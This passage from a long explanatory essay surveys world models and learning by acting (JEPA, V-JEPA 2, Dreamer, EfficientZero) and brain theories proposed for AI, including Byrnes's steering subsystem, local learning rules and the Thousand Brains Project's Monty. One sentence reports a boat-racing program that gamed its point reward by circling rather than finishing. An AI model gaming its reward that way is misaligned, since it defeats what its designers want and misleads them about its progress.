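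Published research suggests that forgetting is the easier part of the problem to solve. Engineers can now train a model on a couple of dozen prepared tasks in sequence with little forgetting, mostly using ideas from machine learning, along with a few older ones from neuroscience. Liu sets a higher standard. He wants a system that gathers its own training data from its experience, works out what problem it faces, and learns from it without overwriting what it knew. No one has demonstrated such a system, and none of the methods described here would obviously lead to one.

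## World models and learning by acting

Liu's ideal system would collect its own training data, so it would have to try things and see what happened, as children do all day. A baby who keeps pushing a spoon off her tray is learning what happens when it falls, and after a few dozen tries she expects the clatter. Many critics of LLMs think text can't replace this kind of learning.

They make three separate claims. The world-model claim is that an intelligent system needs an internal model that predicts what will happen next. The sensory claim is that it must learn this model from sight, sound and touch, because text leaves out too much. The acting claim is that it must learn by acting, because watching isn't enough.

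Almost everyone accepts the world-model claim. The psychologist Kenneth Craik argued in 1943 that the mind carries a small model of reality and of its own possible actions, so it can try out alternatives before acting. People who expect LLMs to suffice can agree if they think a good enough text predictor builds such a model as it learns. But the claim is rather vague. According to *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026), a Chinese overview of the field, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell complains that "world model" has come to stand for whatever current AI lacks, and adds that researchers don't agree on what such a model should contain.

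LeCun is the best-known defender of the sensory claim. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he was still calling LLMs a dead end in July 2026. World Labs co-founder Fei-Fei Li holds a similar view, and CNIL's *From language models to world models* quotes her describing "spatial intelligence" as AI's next frontier.

Sutton and his former student David Silver, who led reinforcement learning at DeepMind, are the main proponents of learning by acting. LeCun accepts only a mild version of this view. He hopes a machine can learn most of what it needs by watching, with a little experience of acting at the end.

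### Predicting the gist

Suppose a model is trained on a video of a ball rolling past a tree on a windy day. It can learn to predict the ball's path, but not how each leaf will flutter. If it has to predict every pixel, it will use much of its capacity on the leaves. When a leaf is equally likely to swing left or right, the prediction with the lowest average squared error is a faint leaf in both places, which never happens.

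LeCun's alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts an abstract summary of the missing part. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes a large version that Meta trained on video.

1. The program cuts a video into small blocks and hides some of them.
2. A network called the encoder turns the visible blocks into lists of numbers, which form the model's representation of the scene.
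3. A second encoder does the same for the whole video, including the hidden blocks.
4. A predictor network takes the visible blocks' representation and the positions of the hidden blocks, and guesses what the second encoder produced for them.

Training adjusts the first encoder and the predictor to reduce the error

‖*P*(*E*(*x*), *m*) − *Ē*(*y*)‖₁.

Here *x* is the visible part of the video, *y* is the whole video, and *m* gives the positions of the hidden blocks. *E* and *Ē* are the two encoders, *P* is the predictor, and the bars mean the sum of the absolute differences, averaged over the hidden blocks. The formula compares encodings rather than pixels. An encoder that records the flutter of each leaf makes prediction harder, so training favours one that records the ball but not the flutter.

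If the encoder gave the same numbers for every video, the predictor would always be right but the representation would be useless, a problem researchers call collapse. V-JEPA 2 avoids it by setting *Ē*'s weights to a slow-moving average of *E*'s past weights, so training can't adjust *Ē* directly. Nobody has a full theory of why this works.

*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) replaced this trick with an explicit penalty, which rises as the representations of many different frames depart from a bell-shaped cloud of points. If every frame had the same representation, they would all fall on a single point and the penalty would be large. The model has only 15 million weights and trains on one graphics chip in a few hours. It also plans up to 48 times faster than a system built on a large pretrained image model.

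Discarding detail can remove information that a robot needs, such as the exact position of a cup's rim. Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues (2026) found in *V-JEPA 2.1* that the original model's representations captured such detail poorly, scoring 22.2 out of 100 on a test of labelling every part of a photograph. They suspected that V-JEPA 2 lost local detail about the visible blocks because its training didn't require it to predict them. When they added those blocks to the training target, the score rose to 33.8, but accuracy at recognising actions in video fell from 72.8% to 62.5%. Applying the same target at several layers of the encoder recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy, and more data, a larger model and higher resolution raised the labelling score to 47.9. The details a model can safely discard seem to depend on the tasks it will be used for.

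### From watching to moving a robot arm

V-JEPA 2 trained on more than a million hours of internet video, over 60 times the 16,000 hours that LeCun estimates a four-year-old has been awake. None of the video came with a record of what anyone was trying to do. Assran and colleagues then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm that people controlled remotely. The predictor uses the current representation and a proposed arm movement to predict the next representation.

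The researchers give the system a photograph of the goal, such as a cup in the gripper. The system samples 800 possible movements, predicts the result of each, and measures how far each predicted result is from the representation of the photograph. It keeps the best few, samples new movements close to them, and repeats this ten times. The arm makes the best movement, the camera takes another picture, and the system plans again. Each movement takes 16 seconds to plan.

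The researchers tested the system in two laboratories that had supplied none of its training data. They compared it with Octo, a model that learns to copy demonstrations. Octo had trained on over a million recordings of robots, and then on the full dataset from which V-JEPA 2's 62 hours came. Each figure is an average over ten attempts in each laboratory.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
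| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

The researchers also adapted Cosmos, a video generation model trained on 20 million hours of video. Cosmos took four minutes to plan each movement and never completed the pick-and-place task. This supports LeCun's case against predicting pixels, at least for controlling robots.

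The robot still needed a good deal of human help. For the pick-and-place tasks, people supplied photographs of the intermediate steps, including one of the object already in the gripper. Without these, the system would have had to plan much further ahead, and its prediction errors build up with every step. The photographs probably explain why the arm succeeded more often at placing a box than at the simpler task of grasping one. The researchers also found a working camera position by trying several by hand.

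V-JEPA 2.1, also from Meta, raised the success rate for grasping by 20%. LeCun has since left Meta to start AMI Labs, which has raised over $1 billion but has no product yet. The company describes its aim in similar terms, as building world models that ignore unpredictable detail and let a system plan by predicting the consequences of its actions. In September 2026 its head of world models, Michael Rabbat, told a conference that the company was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026).

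Newer JEPA research has come from people around LeCun, though it isn't clear how much of it belongs to the company. French Tech Journal (2026) reports that Artem Zholus, who worked on V-JEPA 2, launched RoboJEPA in October. Its predictor has 8 billion weights, compared with 300 million for V-JEPA 2's robot predictor, and it works with several kinds of robot. The developers claim that planning improves predictably with computing power. *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (NYU CDS, 2026), published by LeCun's university, describes a world model that responds to mistaken predictions while planning, for instance when an object turns out to be lighter than expected. That would begin to address the problem of fixed weights.

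### Practising in imagination

A world model can also help a system learn. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program has to try an action for real to find out what it leads to. In model-based reinforcement learning, it first uses real experience to train a world model, then practises inside the model. It starts from a situation it has recorded, chooses an action, and lets the model predict the next situation and the reward. After a few steps, it adjusts its behaviour as if those steps had really happened. This way, a small amount of real experience can supply a great deal of practice.

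Danijar Hafner and colleagues have taken this furthest with a series of systems called Dreamer. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* discusses two of them. DreamerV3, from 2023, used the same settings for more than 150 tasks and matched or beat specialised methods. It was also the first system to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human demonstrations. To reach a diamond, a player has to gather wood, make tools, find iron and dig deep underground. This takes thousands of decisions in a row, so a program that acts at random will almost never find one.

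While DreamerV3 learned by playing Minecraft, Dreamer 4 (2025) learned from about 2,500 hours of recordings of people playing, including their mouse and keyboard actions. It learned to simulate the game from these recordings and then practised in the simulation, without playing the real game during training. In the real game, it became the first system to reach diamonds from recordings alone, although it did so in fewer than 1% of its hour-long attempts. It did much better overall than an earlier system that had used 100 times as much data. Still, 2,500 hours is a lot compared with what people need, since someone who has watched a friend play can usually find diamonds within a few evenings.

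Most of the recordings didn't need action labels. With only 100 hours labelled, Dreamer 4 still learned most of what it learned about the effects of each action when all the recordings were labelled.

EfficientZero V2, which Shengjie Wang and colleagues published in 2024, uses its world model to choose actions as well as to learn. Before each action, it samples several candidates and simulates what would follow. It drops the weaker half, spends more simulation on the rest, and repeats. It also revisits old experience with its improved model to learn more from it.

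The researchers tested it on a set of Atari games with a limit of 100,000 decisions per game. Each decision lasts four frames and the games run at 60 frames a second, so this is a little under two hours of play. The usual score is

(agent's score − random player's score) / (human score − random player's score),

which is 0 for random play and 1 for the human baseline. EfficientZero V2 had a median of 1.29 and a mean of 2.43. A few very high scores pull up the mean, so the median is the better guide, and it is still above the human baseline. The human testers had about two hours of practice too, on top of the head start that familiar objects give people. The program still did badly at games where rewards are rare and a player must explore for a long time to find one.

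Byrnes thinks sample counts should include imagined practice, much as he thinks they should include repeated training on text. AlphaZero, for example, played about 40 million games against itself. If it had needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and had simulated the other 39,999,900 internally, Byrnes would find that interesting, but he would still consider the total an important fact about how the program learns. At an hour a game, a person would need almost 7,000 years of waking life to imagine 40 million games.

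A reader suggested that people might run vast numbers of fast, unconscious simulations, which would make the two cases alike, but Byrnes finds this implausible. As with repeated text, his objection matters for the comparison with people, but much less for an engineer whose system has little real experience to learn from.

World models have not removed the need for data in driving. Waymo trains its driving system on billions of miles in a simulator derived from Google's Genie 3 world model, and Tesla trains in a simulation built from its customers' video. If their systems still learn more slowly than a teenager, it isn't because they have no world model to train in.

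Unlike people, most of these systems cannot plan at several levels of detail. Someone going to the airport decides to take the train and works out the individual steps and turns later. V-JEPA 2 planned only one movement ahead and relied on photographs for the larger plan. LeCun has argued since 2022 for a hierarchy of world models, in which the higher levels predict further ahead in less detail, and a system called H-JEPA appeared in October 2026.

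### What a network can learn about the world from text

If the sensory claim is right, a network trained only on strings of symbols should pick up the patterns in the strings without learning about the things they describe. Two experiments tested this with small networks, and their results support different conclusions.

In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They never showed it a board or told it the rules. When they examined its internal activity, they could read off which squares were black, white or empty. They then altered that activity to flip a piece, and the network changed its predictions to moves that would be legal on the altered board. So the network had built a model of the board and was using it to predict moves.

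In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained similar networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York. The networks gave almost perfect directions, but when the researchers reconstructed the street map those directions implied, it included streets that don't exist and some that would have to pass over others. These errors mattered when there were detours, and closing just 1% of the streets reduced accuracy from nearly 100% to 67%.

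The difference is partly due to the training data. Li's team got its clearest results from games in which the players chose legal moves at random, which produces many unusual board positions, whereas most of the taxi data consisted of sensible routes. When Vafa's team trained a network on random wandering through the same streets, it handled detours much better. A learner that sees only good decisions can't learn what happens after a wrong turn. This gives some support to the claim about acting, since a learner that acts for itself will take many wrong turns, but learning from a record of someone else's wrong turns seems to work about as well.

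These experiments show that text-trained networks can form world models, but also that a network can predict well without having a sound one. They are weaker evidence about frontier models, which are thousands of times larger and also train on images. GPT-6 Astra worked out the hidden rules of ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people, which would be hard to do without modelling how those games behave. The strong version of the sensory claim, that a system built on language can't acquire a usable model of a new environment, now looks wrong. A weaker version is still plausible, because text describes the look and feel of physical objects badly and rarely records details such as how hard to grip a wet glass.

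Developers who turn to video for this knowledge find that video is harder to get than text. Transformer reports that startups pay people to strap cameras to their foreheads while they cook and do laundry. The head of Odyssey, a world-model company, compares today's general-purpose world models to GPT-2 and expects them to need far more data. World Labs, which uses the pixel-predicting approach that LeCun rejects, says in *Atlas* (2026) that its latest model keeps improving with more computing power. When V-JEPA 2's developers increased their collection from 2 million videos to 22 million, average accuracy on six recognition tests rose by only one percentage point. World models have not so far reduced the need for data that critics hold against LLMs.

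### Does a learner have to act?

Deafblind people are difficult for the sensory claim, but they can still act, which makes the acting claim look stronger.

The classic evidence for learning by acting is a 1963 experiment in which Richard Held and Alan Hein raised pairs of kittens in the dark, apart from daily sessions in a small carousel. One kitten walked, and its movement carried the other around in a basket, so both saw much the same things. Only the kittens that walked learned to put out their paws as a surface approached and to avoid an apparent drop, so seeing without acting was not enough for the others to learn to guide their own movements. The passengers caught up after about two days of running free.

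Children may be able to learn a lot without handling many objects. Children with spinal muscular atrophy have very weak muscles, and many never walk. Arnold von Gontard and colleagues tested a group of them in 2002 and found normal intelligence. These children do act in other ways, such as talking, asking for things and choosing where to look, but they have handled far fewer objects than other children.

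There is also a logical reason for a learner to act, since it generally can't tell what its actions cause unless its data include actions and their results. A machine that only watches might notice that people open umbrellas before heavy rain and conclude that opening one causes rain. It would discover its mistake immediately if it could open an umbrella on a sunny day.

The experiments suggest that a model can learn a lot from a little action data. Actions accompanied less than 0.01% of the video that V-JEPA 2 trained on, and 4% was enough for Dreamer 4 to learn most of what its controls do. V-JEPA 2 learned from the actions of people steering a robot arm, and Dreamer 4 from those of people playing Minecraft. Since these actions were not the models' own, the results support LeCun's mild version of the acting claim and count against the strict version, that a machine has to learn from its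 own experience.

### Silver's bet on experience

Silver defends the strict version. In April 2026 he raised over $1 billion for Ineffable Intelligence, a company that will try to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning alone, without human data to imitate. The best argument for this approach is his own work on AlphaZero, which became better than any person at chess and Go without studying a single human game. Learning this way kept AlphaZero from inheriting the habits and blind spots that a system picks up from the people it imitates.

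A chess program can reset the board at any time, and the rules define exactly who has won, but a hospital has no reset and no exact definition of success. A machine that learned medicine by trial and error would need either an enormous number of real patients or a very good simulation, which would itself take data about the world to build. The machine would also need a reward that matched what people want. OpenAI researchers once trained a program to race a boat in a video game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The program learned to score more by going round in circles, and never finished the race.

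Silver could be right that experience will eventually take AI beyond what people know. LLM developers already train their models on experience for this purpose in mathematics and code, but only after pretraining on human text. Ineffable Intelligence has to show that a machine can learn without that pretraining in environments much messier than chess.

### What robots can learn from one demonstration

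Robots are the most direct test of these ideas, and by 2026 researchers were trying to teach them new tasks from a single example. *JEPA-ICL* (2026) is one of several projects that apply in-context learning to robots by giving the robot a demonstration as part of its input. Another, HOST, aims to have a robot learn a skill within seconds from one video of a person.

As with driving, whether this matches human sample efficiency depends on how much earlier experience we count. Researchers now build on robot models that have already had long training. *MachEmbodied-U0* (2026) cites one from Xiaomi that learned from more than 100,000 hours of real robot recordings, which is about as long as a seventeen-year-old has been awake. If a robot with this background can learn a new task from one video, it will be doing roughly what a teenager does, with a comparable amount of earlier experience. But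 the teenager also learned about speech, friendship and algebra in those seventeen years, and robots still can't handle the variety of jobs in an ordinary kitchen.

In 2023 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and a large group of colleagues proposed a harder standard, the embodied Turing test, which compares an artificial animal with a living one. An artificial beaver would have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel would have to jump through trees. Zador's group reasoned that perception and movement took hundreds of millions of years to evolve, while language and abstract thought took very little time. They concluded that once engineers had matched a mouse's abilities, human intelligence might be a fairly small step further.

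AI has not developed in that order. Language models learned to write working software and prove theorems before any robot could live like a mouse, so skill in the physical world isn't a prerequisite for abstract reasoning. The test is still a good measure of what machines lack. Some robots can run and jump over obstacles, but none could feed itself and build a shelter in an unfamiliar wood. An engineer who knew no neuroscience could enter, because the judges would look only at behaviour.

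### Who supplied the ideas

The idea of a world model comes from both the study of the mind and engineering. Assran and colleagues open their paper with the psychologist Craik, who described world models as a mental ability, and with neuroscientists who think the brain constantly predicts its own sensory input. Engineers worked out how to build such models, and *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026), which applies the same architecture to driving, traces them to research on planning and control, including a 1975 work by the engineer Arthur Bryson and Sutton's 1991 work on learning from simulated experience.

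The components of these systems come almost entirely from engineering. In 1993, LeCun and colleagues compared the outputs of paired encoders to check whether two signatures came from the same person. Hiding part of the input and predicting it was a standard way to train language models. V-JEPA 2 searches for good movements using a procedure derived from Reuven Rubinstein's 1997 method for estimating the probability of rare events. EfficientZero V2's search method comes from programs that play board games. The parts of Dreamer that choose and judge actions derive from Sutton and Barto's work on reinforcement learning.

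LeCun's programme therefore has brain-like aims but is only slightly based on the brain. Even if he is right that LLMs are a dead end, that would not support premise 4, because his proposed replacement didn't require a discovery about the brain.

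## What the brain is said to have that AI lacks

LeCun's proposed replacement for LLMs draws little on brain research, but other critics point to particular brain mechanisms that they want AI to copy. Such a mechanism supports premise 4 only if the brain has it, it would help a machine, and engineers would be slow to find it without neuroscience.

### How a flinch becomes attached to a word

Adam Marblestone runs the scientific non-profit Convergent Research and once worked on DeepMind's neuroscience team. In Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, he argues that AI researchers have largely mastered architectures (the layout of a network) and learning rules (how it changes its weights) but have neglected training signals. An LLM's pretraining has one simple goal, predicting the next token. Marblestone suspects that the brain has a great many goals, which differ between regions and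 switch on at different ages, forming a curriculum.

He builds on Byrnes's theory, which divides the brain into two parts. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, holds innate responses and generates rewards. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, hippocampus, amygdala, striatum and cerebellum, produces nothing useful until it has learned from experience. In *Two subsystems*, part 3 of *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety* (revised in 2026), Byrnes says the learning subsystem makes up more than 90% of the brain. Byrnes thinks people and squirrels have roughly similar learning algorithms, but a person's brainstem rewards high social status while a squirrel's rewards burying nuts.

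The sentence "there's a spider on your back" makes people flinch, yet the genome can't connect the word "spider" to the flinch, because the cortex learns its concepts from experience and nobody could say in advance which neurons will represent spiders. Marblestone explains Byrnes's solution to this puzzle in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*.

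1. The steering subsystem has its own crude visual system, the superior colliculus. When something small and dark scuttles towards the body, it triggers a flinch.
2. The cortex has meanwhile learned what spiders are. Some of its neurons are active when the person sees a spider, reads about one or hears the word.
3. Another group of neurons, perhaps in the amygdala, learns to predict the flinch shortly before it happens. Byrnes calls such a predictor a Thought Assessor. It receives input from many cortical neurons and strengthens its connections from the ones that help it predict.
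4. The spider neurons turn out to be good predictors. When somebody later mentions a spider, they become active, the Thought Assessor predicts a flinch, and this prediction sets off the steering subsystem's response.

A minimal version of the predictor would compute *p* = Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ, where *x*ᵢ is 1 if cortical neuron *i* is active and 0 if it isn't. It would then change each weight by η(*f* − *p*)*x*ᵢ, where *f* is 1 if a flinch followed and 0 if not, and η is a small number. Only the weights of active neurons change. The weights from spider neurons rise, and those from neurons that are just as active when nothing happens stay low. The predictor can respond to the word "spider" even if the person has never flinched while hearing it, as long as hearing it activates some of the same neurons as seeing a spider.

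Byrnes proposes hundreds or thousands of these predictors. One might predict laughter, which begins in babies as a response to tickling and other mild, harmless danger. As the child's concepts become more abstract, the same predictor could link laughter to jokes. The theory would also help explain how a small genome can provide a large head start, because a reward function can be as short as a line of code, as Dwarkesh points out.

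Some evidence supports this division of labour. In a 2023 atlas of the mouse brain, a disproportionate number of the cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. Marblestone thinks innate circuits need many cell types because distinctive molecules on the cells let them connect to the right partners without learning. But these regions also control breathing, temperature and hormones, so we would expect them to have varied cells even if they did nothing to guide learning in the cortex.

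Songbirds provide better evidence, because researchers can observe the training signal itself. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and practises its own thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons respond to how closely each note matches the memorised song, but these error signals are suppressed when it sings to a mate. So a brain can compute a reward by comparing its own performance with something it has learned, and switch that reward off when practice is over. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of a learning centre, and this fits the idea of many separate training signals. Marblestone still says the details of the theory are far from validated.

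Simple innate signals can also help a machine. In 2012 Shimon Ullman, Daniel Harari and Nimrod Dorfman built a model that started with a detector for one object making another move. The model used this to learn what hands look like, and then used hands to learn where people were looking, since people tend to look at what they are handling. Reinforcement learning researchers have found that a reward for novelty helps programs explore games where points are rare.

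It is much less clear that AI needs the rest of the human steering subsystem. Marblestone accepts that LLMs have learned language without the social drives that help a child learn it. Byrnes notes that high-functioning sociopaths and autistic people have general intelligence despite very different social instincts. He thinks a machine may need only curiosity, a tendency to pay attention to human language and activity, and perhaps a few signals that help set up its learning system. A speech-recognition program would supply part of this, and he can imagine a competent researcher getting the whole set right after a couple of tries. Marblestone says the main reason to study the steering subsystem is to learn how to give machines good motives, rather than to make them more capable.

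### One algorithm for the whole cortex

Byrnes thinks the important thing LLMs lack is the brain's learning algorithm. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he argues that they are missing a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", and that the cortex proves such a core exists. Humans invented farming, computers and rockets with one brain design, although none of these had any obvious connection to life on the African savannah. The design has to fit in a small genome, and relatively little evolution separates us from chimpanzees. Byrnes expects a machine with the same algorithm to reach human level on something like one gaming graphics card, including for its training.

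He argues for simplicity on the grounds that a general learner can rely only on very broad regularities, such as that patterns recur and that things are made of other things. He can see how an algorithm based on such principles might eventually discover quantum mechanics, but not how an intricate collection of special-purpose tricks could. The argument is reasonable for the learning algorithm, but it leaves open how much wiring the algorithm needs around it.

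The case is stronger if the whole cortex runs roughly the same algorithm. In 2000 Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Mriganka Sur reported redirecting the visual nerves of newborn ferrets into the brain's hearing pathway. As adults, the ferrets responded to light that reached only this pathway as though they saw it. *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, part 2 of Byrnes's series, adds that cortex with three layers gradually gives way to cortex with six. We would expect this from one adjustable algorithm, but not from two unrelated ones.

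Few people think the cortex is completely uniform. One study that Byrnes cites distinguishes 180 areas, and he accepts that they differ in their connections, settings and training signals. Evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker go further and argue that natural selection equipped us with specialised mental modules. The cortex also has some structure before ordinary experience begins. In 1963 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex of very young kittens that responded to edges at particular angles, although the kittens had never seen patterns. But waves of spontaneous activity cross the retina before the eyes open, so some learning may happen then.

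Even if the cortex is uniform, its algorithm need not be simple. In Burger, Ahmad and Fusi's *Will machines ever be intelligent?*, the neuroscience-minded computer scientist Subutai Ahmad describes the repeated circuit of the cortex as universal but complex. Byrnes himself says that nobody knows how it works. Researchers have dozens of conflicting theories about what its layers do, and the simulations based on them are only toy models.

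Birds weaken the argument that AI has to copy that circuit. The telencephalon, mostly cortex and striatum, makes up 87% of the human brain, 79% of the chimpanzee's and 22% of the frog's. Byrnes infers that flexible intelligence requires a very large learning subsystem. The telencephalon makes up 77% of the brain in certain parrots, close to the chimpanzee's share, yet birds have no six-layered cortex. Marblestone suggests that birds may have evolved something cortex-like separately. If so, more than one design works, and engineers could find another.

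Critics also ask why nobody has found such a powerful algorithm if it exists. Byrnes replies that even a simple idea can take a long time to find. People carried suitcases for many years before anyone put wheels on them, and researchers were confused about causal inference for decades until Judea Pearl and others worked out an elegant framework for it. This is a fair answer, but it gives no reason to think brain researchers in particular will find the algorithm.

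### Filling in any blank

Marblestone thinks each area of the cortex might learn to predict any of its inputs from any of the others, which he calls omnidirectional inference. For example, one area could predict what a person will see from what they hear, and another could predict whether a muscle is about to tense.

An LLM predicts in one direction. It learns the probability of a whole text as a product,

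*p*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) = *p*(*x*₁) × *p*(*x*₂ | *x*₁) × … × *p*(*x*ₙ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ₋₁).

In principle this determines the answer to every question about missing words, but some answers take a lot of computation. To find the exact probabilities for the two gaps in "the quick brown fox ___ ___ the lazy dog", the model would have to try every possible pair of tokens and calculate how well the rest of the sentence follows. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are ten billion pairs.

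A learner that predicts in all directions can also get more training tasks from the same data. An LLM makes ten predictions from a ten-word sentence, while a learner that can predict each word from any subset of the other nine could make 10 × 2⁹, or 5,120. These tasks overlap heavily, so they don't contain 512 times as much information, but they might help a learner get more out of scarce data.

Dwarkesh asked why developers couldn't remove the restriction that stops a transformer from looking ahead and train it to predict every token from every other. Marblestone said that this might be enough. In 2018 Google trained BERT to fill in randomly hidden words using the text on both sides, and a model trained in a similar way won BabyLM's smallest language track in 2025. Developers can also teach a model to fill gaps while keeping next-token prediction. In 2022 Mohammad Bavarian and colleagues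 at OpenAI did this with ordinary language models by moving the middle of many training documents to the end, and the models got no worse at normal text.

Marblestone's remaining doubt is about questions that a model hasn't practised. A trained network usually produces an answer in one pass, having done the hard work during training. Researchers call this amortised inference. The alternative is to learn a function *E*(*x*) that is low for plausible combinations of variables and high for implausible ones, so that

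*p*(*x*) ∝ e^(−*E*(*x*)).

The system fixes the variables whose values are known and samples values for the rest until it finds plausible ones. The choice of which variables to fix can wait until an answer is needed. The system could also fix "I get the reward" as true and sample plans that would lead to the reward, so planning would need no separate mechanism.

The brain makes predictions in more than one direction. Rao, Sathish and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI*, note that when one cortical area sends signals forward to another, the second generally sends signals back. Neuroscientists have also found cells that carry predictions or prediction errors. But this evidence does not show that the cortex can predict any variable from any selection of others. Sampling is also slow, and Marblestone finds it odd that perception is so fast if the brain relies on sampling.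 The brain may handle most things in a single pass, as current AI does.

### Learning rules for living tissue

Backpropagation is hard to carry out with neurons, which leads some researchers to think that the brain's learning rule must be different and perhaps better. The difficulty shows up in a network with two layers of weights. Leaving out the usual nonlinear steps, the hidden layer is *h* = *W*₁*x* and the output is *W*₂*h*. If *e* is the target minus the output, backpropagation changes the weights by

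Δ*W*₂ = η*eh*ᵀ and Δ*W*₁ = η(*W*₂ᵀ*e*)*x*ᵀ.

Each change to *W*₂ depends only on the activity arriving at a connection and the error at the neuron it leads to. The changes to *W*₁ also depend on *W*₂, so changing the connections into a hidden neuron requires the strengths of connections further along. A computer can look these up, but a living cell has no obvious way to get them.

The brain's best-established rules are local. In Hebbian learning, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, a connection strengthens when the neurons on both sides are active together. In a three-factor rule, the change also depends on a third signal, such as dopamine. Predictive coding, which Rao developed with Dana Ballard in the 1990s, gives every layer its own errors. A higher layer predicts the activity *r* of the layer below as *Wr*′, where *r*′ is its own activity. The error is ε = *r* − *Wr*′, and the weights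 change by

Δ*W* = ηε*r*′ᵀ.

This formula uses only information available at the connection. But Rao and colleagues point out that, under certain assumptions, the changes it produces converge to those of backpropagation. If the brain learns this way, it uses a workable approximation of a calculation that chips can already do exactly.

Byrnes gives the cerebellum as another example of a biological workaround. It has about 50 billion tiny granule cells, more than half of all the neurons in the human brain. They seem to mix incoming signals at random, and the next layer learns which mixtures are useful. This gives some of the benefit of an extra layer without sending errors back through it. A programmer could instead add a layer that learns, which Byrnes thinks would probably work better.

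Marblestone takes a similar view of the machinery inside cells. A neuron needs elaborate chemistry to adjust its connections, whereas a program just changes numbers. One exception is that some cells in the cerebellum seem to store part of what an animal has learned within the cell itself, such as the delay between a flash of light and a puff of air to the eye. He still thinks most learning consists of changes to connections.

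The brain needs very little power, partly because it stores information where it processes it. If engineers build chips that do the same, a local learning rule, which needs no information from elsewhere, could save a lot of energy. On today's chips, doing many calculations in parallel matters most. The AI researcher Nicolò Fusi, who debated Ahmad, thinks transformers succeeded mainly because they do this well, and that the recurrent networks they replaced were also good enough to learn from the same data.

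Local rules might also reduce forgetting by changing fewer weights. But a Hopfield network, a classic memory model that learns by a Hebbian rule, loses nearly all its memories if it stores more than about 14 for every 100 units. How a network separates its memories seems to matter at least as much as the learning rule.

### A thousand small models

The most direct attempt to build AI from a theory of the cortex is the Thousand Brains Project, led by people who worked with Jeff Hawkins at his company Numenta. It takes its starting point from the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle, who proposed that the cortex consists of many copies of one unit, the cortical column. Ahmad, who is Numenta's chief technology officer, puts the number at about 100,000, with perhaps 50,000 neurons in each. (Byrnes counts 100 million repeating units, so researchers don't even agree on what to count.)

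In Hawkins's theory, each column learns complete models of objects. A column with input from one fingertip senses only a small patch of a mug at a time. It records what it senses and where on the mug, using coordinates attached to the object, which Hawkins calls a reference frame. As the finger moves, the column fills in the mug's shape, and columns that sense other parts then vote on what the object is.

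Leadholm, Clay and colleagues (2025), in *Thousand-Brains Systems*, tested the first working version, which they call Monty. Its learning modules play the part of columns. Each keeps thousands of hypotheses about which object it is sensing, the sensor's location *x* on that object and the object's rotation *R*. When the sensor moves by *d*, its new location on the object should be

*x*′ = *x* + *R*⁻¹*d*.

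If the stored model has the right feature at *x*′, the hypothesis gains support; otherwise it loses support. Monty can choose movements that distinguish between the leading candidates. When one module has narrowed the object to a mug or a bowl and another to a mug or a can, voting identifies it as a mug. A module learns something new by adding features at their locations, which barely disturbs what it has already stored.

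On a standard set of household objects, Monty could recognise an object and its orientation, including orientations it hadn't seen before. The Thousand Brains Project's *Major Milestone Alert* says that Monty outperformed vision transformers, was eight orders of magnitude more efficient, and had no catastrophic forgetting.

These are impressive results for one rather narrow task. Monty's designers gave it three-dimensional coordinates and sensors that report the orientation of a surface, while a vision transformer would have to work out both from images. Much of Monty's advantage may therefore come from being given this information. Leadholm and colleagues also acknowledge that Monty is closely related to methods that robots use to locate themselves on a map. An engineer could have reached a similar design by treating each object as a small map.

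Hawkins's larger claim is that the cortex uses reference frames for everything, including mathematics and politics. A little evidence supports this. Grid cells near the hippocampus fire in a regular pattern as an animal moves, and in 2016 Alexandra Constantinescu and colleagues found a similar pattern in brain scans of people who were thinking about birds whose necks and legs varied in length. But work on Monty hasn't shown that reference frames help a machine with abstract thought. The project's white paper, *The Thousand Brains Project* (2024), calls Monty a simple first-generation system. In *2026/01* (2026), a recorded meeting, the project's team was still discussing how to demonstrate the benefits of building objects from parts, and whether to publish on the subject or spend the time developing Monty.

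### Actions, parts and episodes

Rao and colleagues would keep the transformer and add what they think it lacks, namely actions, compositional structure and episodic memory.

Their argument for the importance of actions starts from the finding that an upcoming movement affects nearly all of a mouse's cortex, including areas that neuroscientists usually call sensory. They propose that each area contains two networks. One predicts the next state from the current state and action, and the other chooses the action. The first network receives a copy of the chosen action, so the system can compare its prediction with what happened. An LLM can write "this avocado is soft" without ever having pressed one. Separating the two networks should also let a system reuse its knowledge of the world when its goals change. Reinforcement learning on an LLM, by contrast, alters the same network that predicts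 text. Still, engineers already know how to build a world model that takes actions as input, since Dreamer and V-JEPA 2 each have one.

Compositional structure means building complicated things from reusable parts. A trip to the grocery store includes getting to the car and driving, which are also parts of a trip to work. In the proposed design, a higher level sets a goal such as "drive to the store" by generating the networks that the lower level uses until it reaches the goal or fails. These networks change the lower level's model of the world as well as its actions, since places can also have repeated parts. A building, for example, may consist of a few kinds of room in different places.

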